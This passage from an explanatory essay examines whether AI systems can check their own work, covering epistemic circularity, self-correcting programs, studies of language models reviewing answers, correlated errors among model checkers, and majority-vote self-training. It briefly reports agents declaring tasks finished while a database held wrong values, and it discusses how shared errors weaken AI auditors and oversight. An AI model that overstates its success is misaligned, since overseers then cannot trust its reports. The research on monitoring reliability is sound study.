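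Michael Titelbaum gives a test for such cases in *Tell Me You Love Me*. He calls an investigation "no-lose" if the investigator knows in advance that it could support a claim but could never count against it. His principle is that an investigation that cannot undermine a claim cannot support it either. In his example, a king who wants to find out whether his jester is a ladies' man orders him, on pain of death, to describe his conquests, and to invent convincing ones if he has none. The king learns nothing about the question from the jester's stories, even if they are all true.

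A gauge that showed full for a month of driving would raise doubts, so Titelbaum also has Roxanne's brother drive the car or add fuel each day, which leaves no suspicious pattern in the readings.

By this standard, the invoice assistant's monthly summary is evidence about only some errors. The comparison with the table could have revealed swapped digits or double entries, so a clean result counts in favour of the assistant's arithmetic. But it could not have revealed a discount missing from the table, so a bookkeeper who treats the clean result as evidence that the table is right is making the same mistake as Roxanne.

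Using a checker without incident also gives no reason to raise an earlier measurement of its reliability. In Jonathan Weisberg's example, a woman who knows that a newspaper is reliable reads its first sentence, takes it as true, and becomes slightly more confident that the next one will be true. Cohen explains that this is a mistake because she has learned what the first sentence says but has gained no new reason to think it true. Similarly, if accountants once measured a checker's miss rate at 5 percent, ten thousand further approvals by that checker are no reason to lower the estimate.

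William Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, is more sympathetic to this kind of reasoning. He considers a track-record argument for the senses, in which someone lists many beliefs that people formed by looking and listening, finds that nearly all of them were true, and concludes that the senses are reliable. But checking those beliefs also requires the senses. If you report a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, Alston has to look out of the window himself to check. A camera doesn't remove this dependence, because someone has to look at the photographs.

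Alston calls the argument *epistemically circular* because anyone who accepts its premises already trusts the senses in practice. It isn't circular in the ordinary logical sense, since the conclusion is not one of the premises. He thinks it can still justify its conclusion, provided that people may trust their senses without first proving them reliable. If they needed that proof, they would also need proof that the proof was reliable, and so on without end. The argument can't convince someone who really doubts the senses. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alston later admitted that a believer in crystal balls could argue in the same way.

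A serious defence of self-checking machines is that people also rely on sources of belief they cannot check independently. Alston calls a source *basic* if every otherwise good argument for its reliability draws on that source, and he thinks that perception, memory and reasoning plausibly qualify. All trust in basic sources is therefore circular at some point. If each source first had to pass a test by another, people would eventually run out of other sources, which is an old sceptical puzzle called the problem of the criterion. People trust their eyes anyway, so it may seem unfair to ask more of a machine.

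The reply works for eyesight but not for a fuel gauge, because a gauge isn't a basic source. Roxanne can check it by putting a dipstick in the tank, and the bookkeeper can ask the purchasing manager what he agreed to. Most correction signals, like the gauge, can be checked against something else. People have to accept circularity in perception, but that doesn't justify accepting it where there is an easy alternative.

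Titelbaum complains that philosophers have said very little about what makes the dipstick an independent check on the gauge. The rank test gives a partial answer, which is that a second reading helps if its errors aren't correlated with those of the first. A dipstick that Roxanne had marked by copying the gauge would fail this test because it would repeat the gauge's errors.

The circularity argument doesn't show that self-checked systems are unreliable. Roxanne's gauge is excellent, and a firm with an excellent checker and no outside evidence may never lose money. An accountant who rereads her own work is in a similar position, so the argument isn't specific to machines. It also applies much less to random faults. The philosopher Alvin Goldman suggested that if vision failed at random, people would notice many contradictions. Self-checking can likewise expose a system that gives a different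 answer each time, but not one that is always wrong in the same way.

### Programs that repair their own answers

The strongest counterexample depends on the difference between random and consistent errors. *Self-testing/correcting with applications to numerical problems* (Rubinfeld, Luby and Blum, 1994) showed that for some mathematical functions, a faulty program can supply nearly everything needed to test and correct its own answers. *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) explains the method and its mathematics.

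A program P is supposed to multiply a whole number from 0 to 99 by 7 and return the last two digits of the result, but it gives wrong answers on 5 of the 100 inputs, and nobody knows which ones. One of them is 30. The right answer is 10, because 7 × 30 = 210, but P returns 15 every time, so running it on 30 again doesn't reveal the error.

The function f that P should compute is *linear*, which means that f(x + s) = f(x) + f(s). (All sums here keep only their last two digits.) It follows that:

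f(x) = f(x + s) − f(s)

To find the answer for 30 without running P on 30, the corrector picks a random number s, say 45, and runs P on 30 + 45 = 75 and on 45. P returns 25 and 15, and the difference is 10, which is correct.

Every s is equally likely, so x + s is equally likely to be any of the 100 inputs. Each of the two calls has a 5 percent chance of landing on a bad input, so one trial fails at most 10 percent of the time. The corrector repeats the procedure with a new s each time and takes the majority answer. With 11 trials, the majority can be wrong only if at least six fail, which has a chance of at most about 0.03 percent. This takes 22 calls to P instead of one. The guarantee holds for every input, including the five on which P always fails.

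The method works for many other functions. *A Theory for Probabilistic Polynomial-Time Reasoning* (2026) states that, for linear functions in general, the error of a single trial is at most proportional to the share of inputs on which the program is wrong. Functions that allow this repair are called *random self-reducible*, meaning that the answer for any input follows easily from the answers for randomly chosen inputs. Blum and his colleagues proved that every such function has a self-corrector, according to *Systematic Use of Random Self-Reducibility against Physical Attacks* (2024). Warmbrand's examples include multiplying whole numbers, polynomials and matrices.

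This looks like exactly what the earlier arguments ruled out, but it depends on three conditions.

A majority vote over repeated trials can guarantee a reliable result only if program P is wrong on fewer than 25 percent of inputs. If P were wrong on 30 percent, a single trial could fail up to 60 percent of the time. Someone therefore has to check P's error rate. Warmbrand points out that comparing P with a second program is risky because the second may well contain the same mistake. The alternative is a self-tester, which picks random pairs of inputs and checks whether P's answer for their sum equals the sum of its answers for each input.

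Warmbrand calculates how many random checks are needed to test a program for multiplication modulo a given number. At a confidence level of 99 percent, about 7,100 are enough to pass any program that is wrong on at most 1 in 864 inputs and reject any that is wrong on at least 1 in 16. A program with an error rate between those limits may pass or fail. Unlike Roxanne's test, this one can reject the program it is testing. In the procedure that *Some Applications of Coding Theory in Computational Complexity* describes, the user discards any program the tester rejects and uses the corrector only with one it accepts.

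The corrector also has to choose its queries at random, and P has to treat each one separately. A program that remembered earlier calls could detect that two inputs differed by 30 and adjust its answers to differ by 15. Asking a language model the same question in eleven wordings is very different from making eleven random queries, because the wordings all concern the same fact, and a model that lacks the fact may get every one wrong. If the trials always fail together, a majority of 11 is wrong 10 percent of the time, not 0.03 percent. Only experiments can show how often language models repeat their mistakes in this way.

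The third condition is that somebody knows, independently of the program, what structure the right answers have. Suppose P multiplies by 8 instead of 7. For every s, P(x + s) − P(s) is 8x, so all 11 trials give 40 as the answer for 30. The program also passes every linearity check, because multiplying by 8 is linear. Passing shows only that P is close to some linear function, which may be the wrong one.

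The full self-tester therefore also compares the answers for neighbouring inputs. In this example, raising the input by 1 should raise the answer by 7. A program that multiplies by 8 fails immediately, but only because the person who wrote the test supplied the number 7.

Most of the work that people give to AI systems has no such structure. For example, no formula connects the right advice on one contract to the right advice on a randomly chosen contract. Bookkeeping has more of this structure. If a supplier's discount is a fixed percentage, the payment due on a 10,000 dollar bill equals the sum of the payments due on bills of 4,000 and 6,000 dollars, so the invoice assistant could use linearity to catch some of its arithmetic errors without human help. But this check would not reveal the missing discount, because paying 100 percent of every bill is as linear as paying 95 percent. The neighbour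 check would reveal it, since one more dollar on the bill should add 95 cents to the payment. To run that check, the assistant would need the 95-cent figure, which follows from the purchasing manager's email and is not in the table.

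## How well language models check their own work and each other's

Researchers have tested how well language models detect their own errors by asking them to review their answers, planting errors in their text, and comparing the mistakes of different models. Early models often made their answers worse by reviewing them. Newer models do better, but the errors they miss tend to be ones they would make again, and often ones that other models would make too.

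### Asking a model to review its answer

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes tests in which four models answered questions, looked for problems in their answers, and answered again. The models received no outside feedback, and with the standard instructions all four did worse after two rounds of review. GPT-4 fell from 95.5 to 89 percent on grade-school maths problems, and GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8 to 41.8 percent on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. The wrong options in the multiple-choice test often look relevant, so being told to reconsider may have pushed the model towards one of them.

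Earlier studies had reported large gains from self-correction. Huang and colleagues found that some of these studies had used the answer key to stop the review as soon as the model got the right answer. With the key, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose to 89.7 percent on the everyday questions. Much of this gain comes from the key itself, because even a program that guessed again at random whenever the key marked its answer wrong would improve.

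All four models are long out of date, but the experiment exposed a problem for any checker, which is that a review can spoil right answers as well as repair wrong ones. Let *a* be the share of answers that are right at the start, *R* the share of wrong answers that the review repairs, and *S* the share of right answers that it spoils. The review raises accuracy only if:

R(1 − a) > S × a

A model that is right half the time becomes more accurate by reviewing its answers as long as R, the share of its wrong answers that it corrects, is larger than S, the share of its right answers that it changes to wrong ones. At 95 percent accuracy, R has to be more than 19 times S because there are so few wrong answers to correct. A more accurate model therefore has to review its work much more carefully to break even.

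The repair rate may also fall as models improve. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, gave three models 500 of the harder problems from a grade-school maths test and asked each model to review the ones it got wrong:

| Model | Wrong answers | Repaired | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 5 (16.7%) | 6–35% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 168 | 45 (26.8%) | 20–34% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 43 (29.1%) | 22–37% |

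The strongest of the three models corrected the smallest share of its own errors. Li's explanation is that models rechecking their work catch arithmetic slips but repeat misunderstandings of the problem, and that slips make up a smaller share of strong models' errors. The models themselves classified 22 percent of DeepSeek-Chat's errors as miscalculations, compared with 62 percent of GPT-3.5's. The hypothesis is plausible, but the evidence is weak because DeepSeek-Chat made only 30 errors, the confidence intervals overlap, and better models have since replaced all three.

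Li did not ask the models to review their right answers. DeepSeek-Chat had 470 right answers and repaired five wrong ones, so changing just six of the 470 to wrong answers would have left it with fewer right answers than it started with.

A model can also correct an error without detecting it. When Li asked Claude 3 Haiku whether its wrong solutions were correct, it said that 90 percent of them were. Yet it corrected 29 percent when told to check the solution and fix any errors. It had apparently solved some of the problems again from scratch.

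In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) counted both the wrong answers that models corrected and the right answers that models changed to wrong ones. They tested eight open models, with 3 to 120 billion parameters, on maths, science and common-sense problems. Each model wrote its solution one step at a time and then judged whether its answer was right. If it decided the answer was wrong, it identified the first faulty step and resumed from the step before it.

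When an answer key was used to choose which solutions to redo, this method improved accuracy by 20 to 40 percent over ordinary step-by-step reasoning. The models could often find the faulty step once they knew there was one. When they judged their own answers, they flagged 68 percent of the wrong ones but also 33 percent of the right ones. The procedure changed 10.9 percent of the right answers to wrong ones and corrected 6.2 percent of the wrong ones. At those rates, a review lowers the accuracy of any model whose initial accuracy is above about 36 percent.

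The models got worse at recognising right answers as the rounds went on. Much of the damage came from two situations. When a model flagged an answer but couldn't name a faulty step, the procedure spoiled 51 percent of the right answers, and when the model ran out of rounds, it spoiled 77 percent. Samanta and colleagues changed the procedure to keep the original answer in both cases, and it then repaired more answers than it spoiled. The change doesn't require better judgement from the model, because it only stops the model from acting on its least reliable objections.

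### Errors in a model's own text

A model can miss an error because it lacks the relevant knowledge or because it has that knowledge but doesn't apply it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated these causes by planting the same error either in a user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply. In the simplest example, the model corrects a user who writes that 1 + 1 is 3, but when the same statement is planted in the model's reply, the model ends the reply without correcting it.

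Tsui calls the difference the *self-correction blind spot*. It compares how often a model reaches the right final answer in the two conditions:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in its own text ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's text)

The blind spot averaged 64.5 percent across 14 open models that answer without a long chain of reasoning. For Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model from 2025, it was 41.4 percent. This percentage is how much less often the model recovered from errors in its own text than from the same errors in users' messages, not the share of its own errors that it missed. For example, a model with a blind spot of that size that recovered from 80 of 100 errors in users' messages would recover from about 47 of them in its own text.

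Tsui recovered most of the lost ability by adding the word "Wait" after the planted error and letting the model continue, which reduced the blind spot by 89 percent on average. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-32B rose from 4.5 to 79 percent accuracy. Training data probably explain this. In most of the ordinary collections of example answers that Tsui examined, the typical answer contained no word that announces a correction, such as "wait" or "however", so models trained on them get few examples of self-correction. "Wait" may work because a second look often follows it in the much larger body of text that models learn from first.

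Every item in the benchmark contains an error, so these results don't show how many right answers "Wait" would turn into wrong ones. The planted errors also weren't the model's own, and it would not have made many of them. Tsui therefore collected errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models as if a user had written them. The models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 percent of them. Attributing the other errors to a user made no difference, perhaps because the models didn't know the right answer.

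### Whether the checker makes the worker's mistakes

In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether models make mistakes as checkers on the same cases they get wrong as workers. Six small open models answered questions about medical images, and each then judged its own answers in a fresh session. On average, the models accepted 71 percent of their wrong answers. In 27 of 30 combinations of model and dataset, they accepted wrong answers at a higher rate than they rejected right ones.

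Each model then judged wrong answers from all six, without knowing which model had given them. Some models accept nearly everything, and some give wrong answers that any checker is more likely to accept, so Jin and colleagues adjusted statistically for both effects. All six models were still more likely to accept their own errors, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times as high as for another model's. A checker that would accept another model's error half the time would accept a comparable error of its own about 70 to 90 percent of the time.

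This probably happens because the model misreads the image the same way twice. When Jin and colleagues had the models solve the failed questions again without seeing the first answer, 79 percent of the new answers repeated the original error or were compatible with it. Hiding the first answer keeps it from influencing the second but gives the model no new information. In a longer test, the models used their own verdicts to revise their answers over five rounds and corrected 1.5 to 5.9 percent of the wrong answers, depending on the dataset.

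Checking worked better when the model was asked a narrower question. Jin and colleagues gave the model the original answer and a rival one, and had it identify the smallest visible difference between them, such as which side of the body a finding is on. In a fresh session, the model then looked only for that difference, without seeing either answer. This check overturned 24 percent of the wrong answers that had been accepted (2,809) and 12 percent of the right ones (1,064).

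These results may not apply to the strongest models, since the largest of the six has about 8 billion parameters. Medical images are also unusually hard. Five of the models accepted wrong answers 22 to 34 percentage points less often on general images.

### Where self-correction works

Developers train *reasoning models* to write out a long chain of thought before answering, and these models often correct a mistake partway through. Tsui found that their blind spot, the extent to which they correct their own errors less often than a user's, was close to zero and sometimes negative. One of them, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, recovered from 66 percent of realistic errors in its own text and from 63 percent of the same errors in a user's. It still gave a wrong final answer about a third of the time.

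Training specifically for self-correction also helps. Tsui trained a small Llama model on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections, and its blind spot shrank by 76 percent. Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded a Gemini model for improving its answer on a second attempt. On competition maths, the model's second attempts were 11 percentage points less accurate than its first before the training, and 4 points more accurate afterwards. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a 2024 survey of such experiments, lists large-scale training and reliable feedback from outside the model among the conditions under which self-correction works.

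Some answers are also much easier to check than to find. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some searching, but checking the answer 83 × 97 takes one multiplication, which ordinary software can do exactly. The invoice assistant's arithmetic is likewise much easier to check than to do, but checking its table for missing discounts is not much easier than finding the discounts.

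These experiments didn't measure how often the flagship models of late 2026 repaired or spoiled answers, and those models may do much better. But at least some strong models of mid-2026 still had trouble telling when they were likely to be wrong. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) showed six models three handwritten exam answers about happiness and asked them to match each answer to a writer aged 17, 28 or 45. With no other context, Claude Fable 5 got 94 percent of the matches right and reported an average confidence of 67 percent. DeepSeek V4 got 23 percent right, below the 33 percent expected from guessing, and reported 88 percent confidence.

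In five of the six models, stated confidence either had no relation to correctness or was higher on wrong answers. A system that asked for human help only when its confidence was low would have asked at the wrong times. Lee's test used only three short texts, and they were misleading because the youngest writer used the most formal language. The test shows that stated confidence can be unreliable, but it doesn't measure how common the problem is.

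### What a second checker adds

If a model tends to repeat its own mistakes, a second model seems a natural remedy. Its value depends on which errors it misses. Suppose two checkers each miss 10 percent of errors. If their misses are independent, both miss the same error 1 percent of the time, because 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. If they always miss the same errors, 10 percent still get through and the second checker adds nothing. For two checkers with the same miss rate *m* and a correlation *ρ* between their misses, the general rule is:

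joint miss rate = m² + ρm(1 − m)

With m = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, the joint miss rate is 5.5 percent. The second checker then removes 45 percent of the errors the first one missed, whereas an independent checker would remove 90 percent. The checkers' logs don't show the joint miss rate, for the same reason that a single checker's logs don't show its own miss rate.

Some systems average the scores of several checkers. If each score has variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, the average of *n* scores has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. The average of *k* independent scores has variance σ²/k. Setting the two equal gives the *effective number of votes*:

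k = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Nine checkers with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 9/5 = 1.8 independent ones. The table gives the result for other panels:

| Correlation ρ | 3 checkers | 9 checkers | 100 checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 9.0 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 9.2 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

As the panel grows, the effective number of independent checkers approaches 1/ρ, so at a correlation (ρ) of 0.5, even a million checkers reduce random error no more than two independent ones would. The formula also covers only random error. If every checker scores a faulty piece of work two points too high, the average will be two points too high, however many checkers there are.

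In Samanta and colleagues' experiment, repeated checks by the same model caught few more errors than a single check. Each model judged an answer nine times. A single verdict flagged 68 percent of wrong answers, and a majority of the nine flagged 70 percent. If the verdicts had been independent, the majority would have flagged about 88 percent. All nine verdicts flagged 35 percent of wrong answers, compared with the 3 percent expected from independent verdicts. None of the nine flagged about 1 wrong answer in 20, which would almost never happen if the verdicts were independent.

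These shares fit a correlation of very roughly 0.45, which would make nine verdicts about as informative as two independent ones. The estimate pools eight models and six sets of problems, so part of the correlation comes from differences between models and between sets. It may be lower for one model on one kind of problem.

Repetition helps more when a model solves the problem again than when it judges a finished answer. In one of Huang and colleagues' tests, GPT-3.5 solved 76.7 percent of maths problems on a single attempt. Taking the most common answer from nine attempts raised this to 88.2 percent, so many of its errors varied between attempts. When copies of the model debated their answers, and so could talk each other into the same mistake, they reached only 83 percent with the same total of nine responses.

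### Programs and models that fail together

Engineers met this problem long before language models. In the 1970s and 1980s, some proposed writing several versions of a critical program separately, running them side by side and choosing the output by vote. This would be as reliable as they hoped only if the versions failed independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson (1986) tested whether they did in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Students at two American universities, working separately from one specification, wrote 27 versions of a program that decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile.

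Knight and Leveson ran every program on a million test cases. Six never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1 percent of cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times as many as expected if the failures were independent. On two of those cases, eight programs failed. The students had worked separately, but Knight and Leveson thought that some parts of the problem might be harder for everyone.

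Language models also make many of the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. Two accurate models will often agree because both are right, so Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong and measured how often they chose the same wrong answer. For 71 models on one leaderboard, the average was 60 percent, compared with 33 percent for random choices. For 349 models on another, the average was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent for random choices.

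Models agreed on wrong answers more often when they came from the same company or had the same underlying architecture. More accurate models also agreed more, even when both company and architecture differed. In *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel and colleagues (2025) used a different measure of similarity, which includes the probabilities models give to each option. They also found, as Kim and colleagues report, that more capable models make more similar mistakes. If that trend continues, a firm that replaces both its assistant and its auditor with better models will have fewer errors, but the auditor may miss a larger share of those that remain.

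A checker that solves each problem itself and flags any answer that differs from its own misses an error only when it makes the same one. Suppose the checker also fails half of the questions the worker got wrong. If it gives the same wrong answer as the worker on 60 percent of those, it misses 30 percent of the worker's errors. If it instead chose at random among three wrong options, it would miss about 17 percent. Kim and colleagues saw this effect when they used models' answers in place of the answer key. Each model used this way overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially ones from its own company, because it marked shared mistakes as correct.

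The models in that comparison are now old. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested newer ones and also examined whether a different kind of judge makes different mistakes. The *decision models*, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, return a probability for each permitted verdict without an explanation. The language-model judges were GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which all reason before they answer. The judges scored 5,003 items that people had already scored, including essays, chatbot replies and chemistry answers.

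Rao and Callison-Burch selected the decision models' most confident errors, 12 from each of seven sets of items scored on graded scales. The language models repeated 96 percent of these errors for Jev and 86.5 percent for the Decider. From each judge's rate of giving the same wrong score on similar items, Rao and Callison-Burch estimated that independent errors would have produced about 50 and 48 percent. More expensive models from the same three companies still repeated 95 and 80 percent.

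Confident errors matter most when a cheap judge decides the easy cases and passes doubtful ones to a better judge. The cheap judge doesn't pass on its confident errors, and the better judge would mostly have confirmed them anyway. These two-stage systems saved a lot of money because the language models cost 16 to 357 times as much as the decision models. But with the standard language models as the second stage, they beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points. The median verdict of several judges did not clearly beat the best single judge either.

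Some of these errors may not be real errors. Jev made 72 confident errors on items that several people had scored, and 62 of them were on items where those people disagreed. The high rate of repetition could therefore partly reflect a reasonable reading that the judges share but most raters did not. The models also never received some of the instructions given to the human raters, and Rao and Callison-Burch did not test the companies' strongest models.

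### Tempting wrong answers

Two models can make the same mistake without having learned it from the same source, because some wrong answers are tempting. If a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, many people independently say that the ball costs 10 cents, though it costs 5. The 33 percent baseline in Kim and colleagues' study assumes that all wrong options are equally tempting, so some of the gap between 33 and 60 percent may come from the wording of the options.

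Differences in how hard errors are to spot have a similar effect. Suppose two checkers make independent mistakes on each item, and a fifth of the errors are hard to see while the rest are obvious. Each checker misses half of the hard errors and none of the obvious ones, or 10 percent of all errors. Both miss the same hard error a quarter of the time, so together they miss 5 percent of all errors. That is five times the 1 percent obtained by multiplying their overall miss rates, and it can happen even if the checkers have nothing in common.

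Tempting wrong answers can't be the only reason models miss errors or agree on them. An answer that tempted all models equally would fool every checker, but Jin and colleagues found that each model was especially likely to accept its own errors. Tempting answers also don't explain why models from the same company agree more often than others. In the larger of Kim and colleagues' two leaderboard datasets, sharing a company raised agreement on wrong answers by about 7 percentage points, and sharing an architecture raised it by about 8. Both effects are much smaller than the 29 points by which the average pair's agreement exceeded that expected from random choice. The rest could come from tempting options, from training data that nearly all companies use, or from both. Rao and Callison-Burch say that their data can't separate such causes either.

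The cause of shared errors doesn't change how many get through today, but it affects how a firm should reduce them. If models share errors because they share a developer, an auditor from another company should catch more of them. If the material tends to mislead any reader, giving the auditor different material helps more than changing the auditor. The invoice firm is an extreme case of this, because any auditor that has only the table will miss the discount.

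## How uncorrected errors return as input

An uncaught error often becomes input for later work. If the invoice assistant fills gaps in its table from its own past payments, one overpayment is recorded as the agreed price for the next bill. When a language model makes a mistake during a long task, the mistake stays in the *context*, the text that the model reads before each new step. Mistakes can also enter training when developers use the model's own verdicts to choose which answers to reinforce. A wrong verdict then changes the model itself.

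### Errors at a constant rate

Suppose an agent gets each step right 99 percent of the time, its errors are independent, and any uncorrected error ruins the task. If it corrects none of its errors, it completes a 100-step task about 37 percent of the time (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). If it catches and repairs nine errors in ten, one step in 1,000 stays wrong, and it completes the task about 90 percent of the time.

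Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give the general formula. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, the number of steps *H* that a model can complete with probability *s* is:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

An agent with 99 percent accuracy per step has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without an error. At 99.9 percent, it has the same chance of completing about 693, so correcting nine in ten errors lets it take on tasks ten times as long. This is a good argument for self-correction, but it assumes that one mistake doesn't make later mistakes more likely.

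### When one error makes the next more likely

Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, examined 2,518 agent runs in software engineering, computer use and science. For the first two fields, they had labels that marked every step as right or wrong:

| | Software engineering | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| Next step is wrong after a right step | 3.0% | 5.3% |
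| Next step is wrong after a wrong step | 40.4% | 58.1% |

Some of this jump probably comes from task difficulty, since a hard task produces errors close together even if none of them causes the next. To find out whether errors cause further errors, a researcher has to change the history while keeping the task the same.

Sinha and colleagues tested models on a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model gets a list of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. On every turn it receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but even the best of the first group, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

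Sinha and colleagues scored each turn by whether the model had added correctly to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. Accuracy per turn still fell as the task went on. They then replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones containing a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy on turn 100. With an error-free history, models of more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models became. Sinha and colleagues call this *self-conditioning*. It may occur because models learn to continue a text in the way that best fits what came before, so earlier wrong sums could make another wrong sum more likely.

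Larger models coped better with long histories but were still prone to self-conditioning, in which old errors cause new ones. Reasoning before each answer removed this effect. Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on were as accurate on turn 100 after a history of wrong answers as after a history of correct ones. But a turn counted as correct if the model added correctly to a total that was already wrong, so old errors could remain in the total even when they caused no new ones.

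Other remedies had mixed results. When Sinha and colleagues told models to recheck the total on every turn, the Gemma 3 models improved at first but then ran out of context because the checks used so much text. The Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes during the check. Deleting all but the latest turns worked better, but this is only possible when those turns contain everything the model needs, as they do for a running total.

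### Failed attempts that shape the next one

Reasoning models are less well protected against an old error when it concerns their current problem. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models problems from eight sets covering maths, science, code and puzzles. Sometimes the model saw only the problem, and sometimes it also saw one or two wrong solutions, with an instruction to check each before writing its own. The wrong solutions came from the three open models that did best on each set, and Cheng and colleagues kept only problems those models sometimes solved and sometimes failed.

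On the maths sets, most open models lost roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. These are the results for 13 problems from a 2025 competition, with 16 attempts at each:

| Model | Accuracy with no draft | Accuracy with one wrong draft |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.2% | 90.4% |
| GPT-5 | 87.5% | 81.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.8% | 55.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.8% | 31.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9% | 18.8% |

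The strongest models lost little, and they lost nothing on some of the other maths sets. If that pattern continues, this problem may hardly affect the newest models on questions that are easy for them.

Cheng and colleagues also tested whether the new solutions resembled the wrong drafts. They used the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers with ordinary arithmetic to make 24. Each solution can be drawn as a tree of operations, and the number of edits needed to turn one tree into another measures how different they are. Solutions written after a wrong draft were closer to that draft than solutions written without it. The models kept part of the draft's structure in their new solutions rather than simply copying its answer.

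On most tasks, telling a model that the draft was wrong did not remove the draft's effect. Some models recovered when they worked out for themselves that the draft was wrong, but GPT-OSS-20B still did badly. Its accuracy gradually fell when it revised its own answers over several rounds, whereas a majority vote over separate attempts became more accurate. Training it to start afresh after rejecting a draft raised its accuracy with one wrong draft from 17.5 to 40.6 percent on a set of ten problems. This was still below the 51.9 percent it reached with no draft, and the training also made it worse at using correct drafts.

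Removing errors from an agent's history can make its later work less accurate if the errors remain in its files or database. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang et al., 2026) tested this at 319 saved points where an agent had stored a wrong value during a planning task, with GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 carrying on from there. A note that named the mistake and gave the right value raised the share of upcoming values that ended up correct to 66 percent, from 51 percent with an equally long note that contained no information. Editing the history so that the agent appeared to have stored the right value already lowered the share from 50 to 44 percent. The right value was visible in both cases, but the edited history made it look as if nothing needed repair.

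The same mismatch arises without any editing. In the 1,350 original runs, agents declared the task finished 1,074 times. In 393 of those cases (37 percent), the database held a wrong value, and a system message had confirmed only that the value was stored. The message was true, but an agent that reads it as proof of success has the same problem as the invoice assistant with its table.

Better correction signals seem to help agents recover. In Rahman and colleagues' runs, software-engineering agents failed to notice their first mistake in 76 percent of cases but still solved the task 72 percent of the time, because failing tests and error messages exposed what they had missed. Computer-use agents usually noticed their first mistake but solved only 19 percent of the tasks. The tasks also differed, so feedback may not explain the whole gap. Across both kinds of task, 84 percent of failed runs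 ended on a step that looked correct by itself, so anyone who read only the end would have missed the failure.

### Training on the model's own verdicts

An error in an agent's context disappears when the task ends unless the agent has saved it, but an error in training lasts longer. Developers often train reasoning models by rewarding answers that match an answer key, but keys are expensive, and for some questions nobody has one. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) describes a research programme that aims to automate the whole process, with the model collecting its own data, selecting the best of it and training on the result.

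One popular method uses a majority vote in place of the key. The model answers the same question many times, the training program treats the most common answer as correct, and the model is rewarded for giving it. This works if the most common answer is right. Suppose instead that 40 percent of the answers are right, 45 percent share one wrong answer, and the other 15 percent are scattered. The vote picks the wrong answer. If each round of training doubled the weight of the rewarded answer relative to the others, the shares would change like this:

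| Round | Right answer | Popular wrong answer | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 45% | 15% |
| 1 | 28% | 62% | 10% |
| 2 | 17% | 77% | 6% |
| 3 | 10% | 87% | 4% |
| 5 | 3% | 96% | 1% |

Real training is less regular, but the direction is the same. Agreement rises from 45 to 96 percent while accuracy falls from 40 to 3 percent. If the right answer had started with 45 percent of the votes and the wrong one with 40, agreement would have risen in the same way, but accuracy would have risen too. A developer who sees only the votes can't tell whether accuracy is rising or falling.

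Taking more samples makes a majority vote more stable, but it doesn't correct a wrong majority. On a yes-or-no question that a model gets right 45 percent of the time, a vote among nine answers is wrong 62 percent of the time, and a vote among 1,001 is wrong more than 99 percent of the time. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this. It separates the error due to too few samples, which shrinks quickly as more are taken, from the error due to a wrong majority, which doesn't shrink. It concludes that a wrong majority generally can't be identified without outside supervision.

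*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that such majorities are more common on hard questions. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) reports that a common training method worsens the problem when few answers agree, because it scales each reward by how unusual it is within its group. A wrong answer with little support can therefore have a large effect. If 10 percent of the answers earn the reward, each pushes the model three times as hard as it would if 50 percent had earned it.

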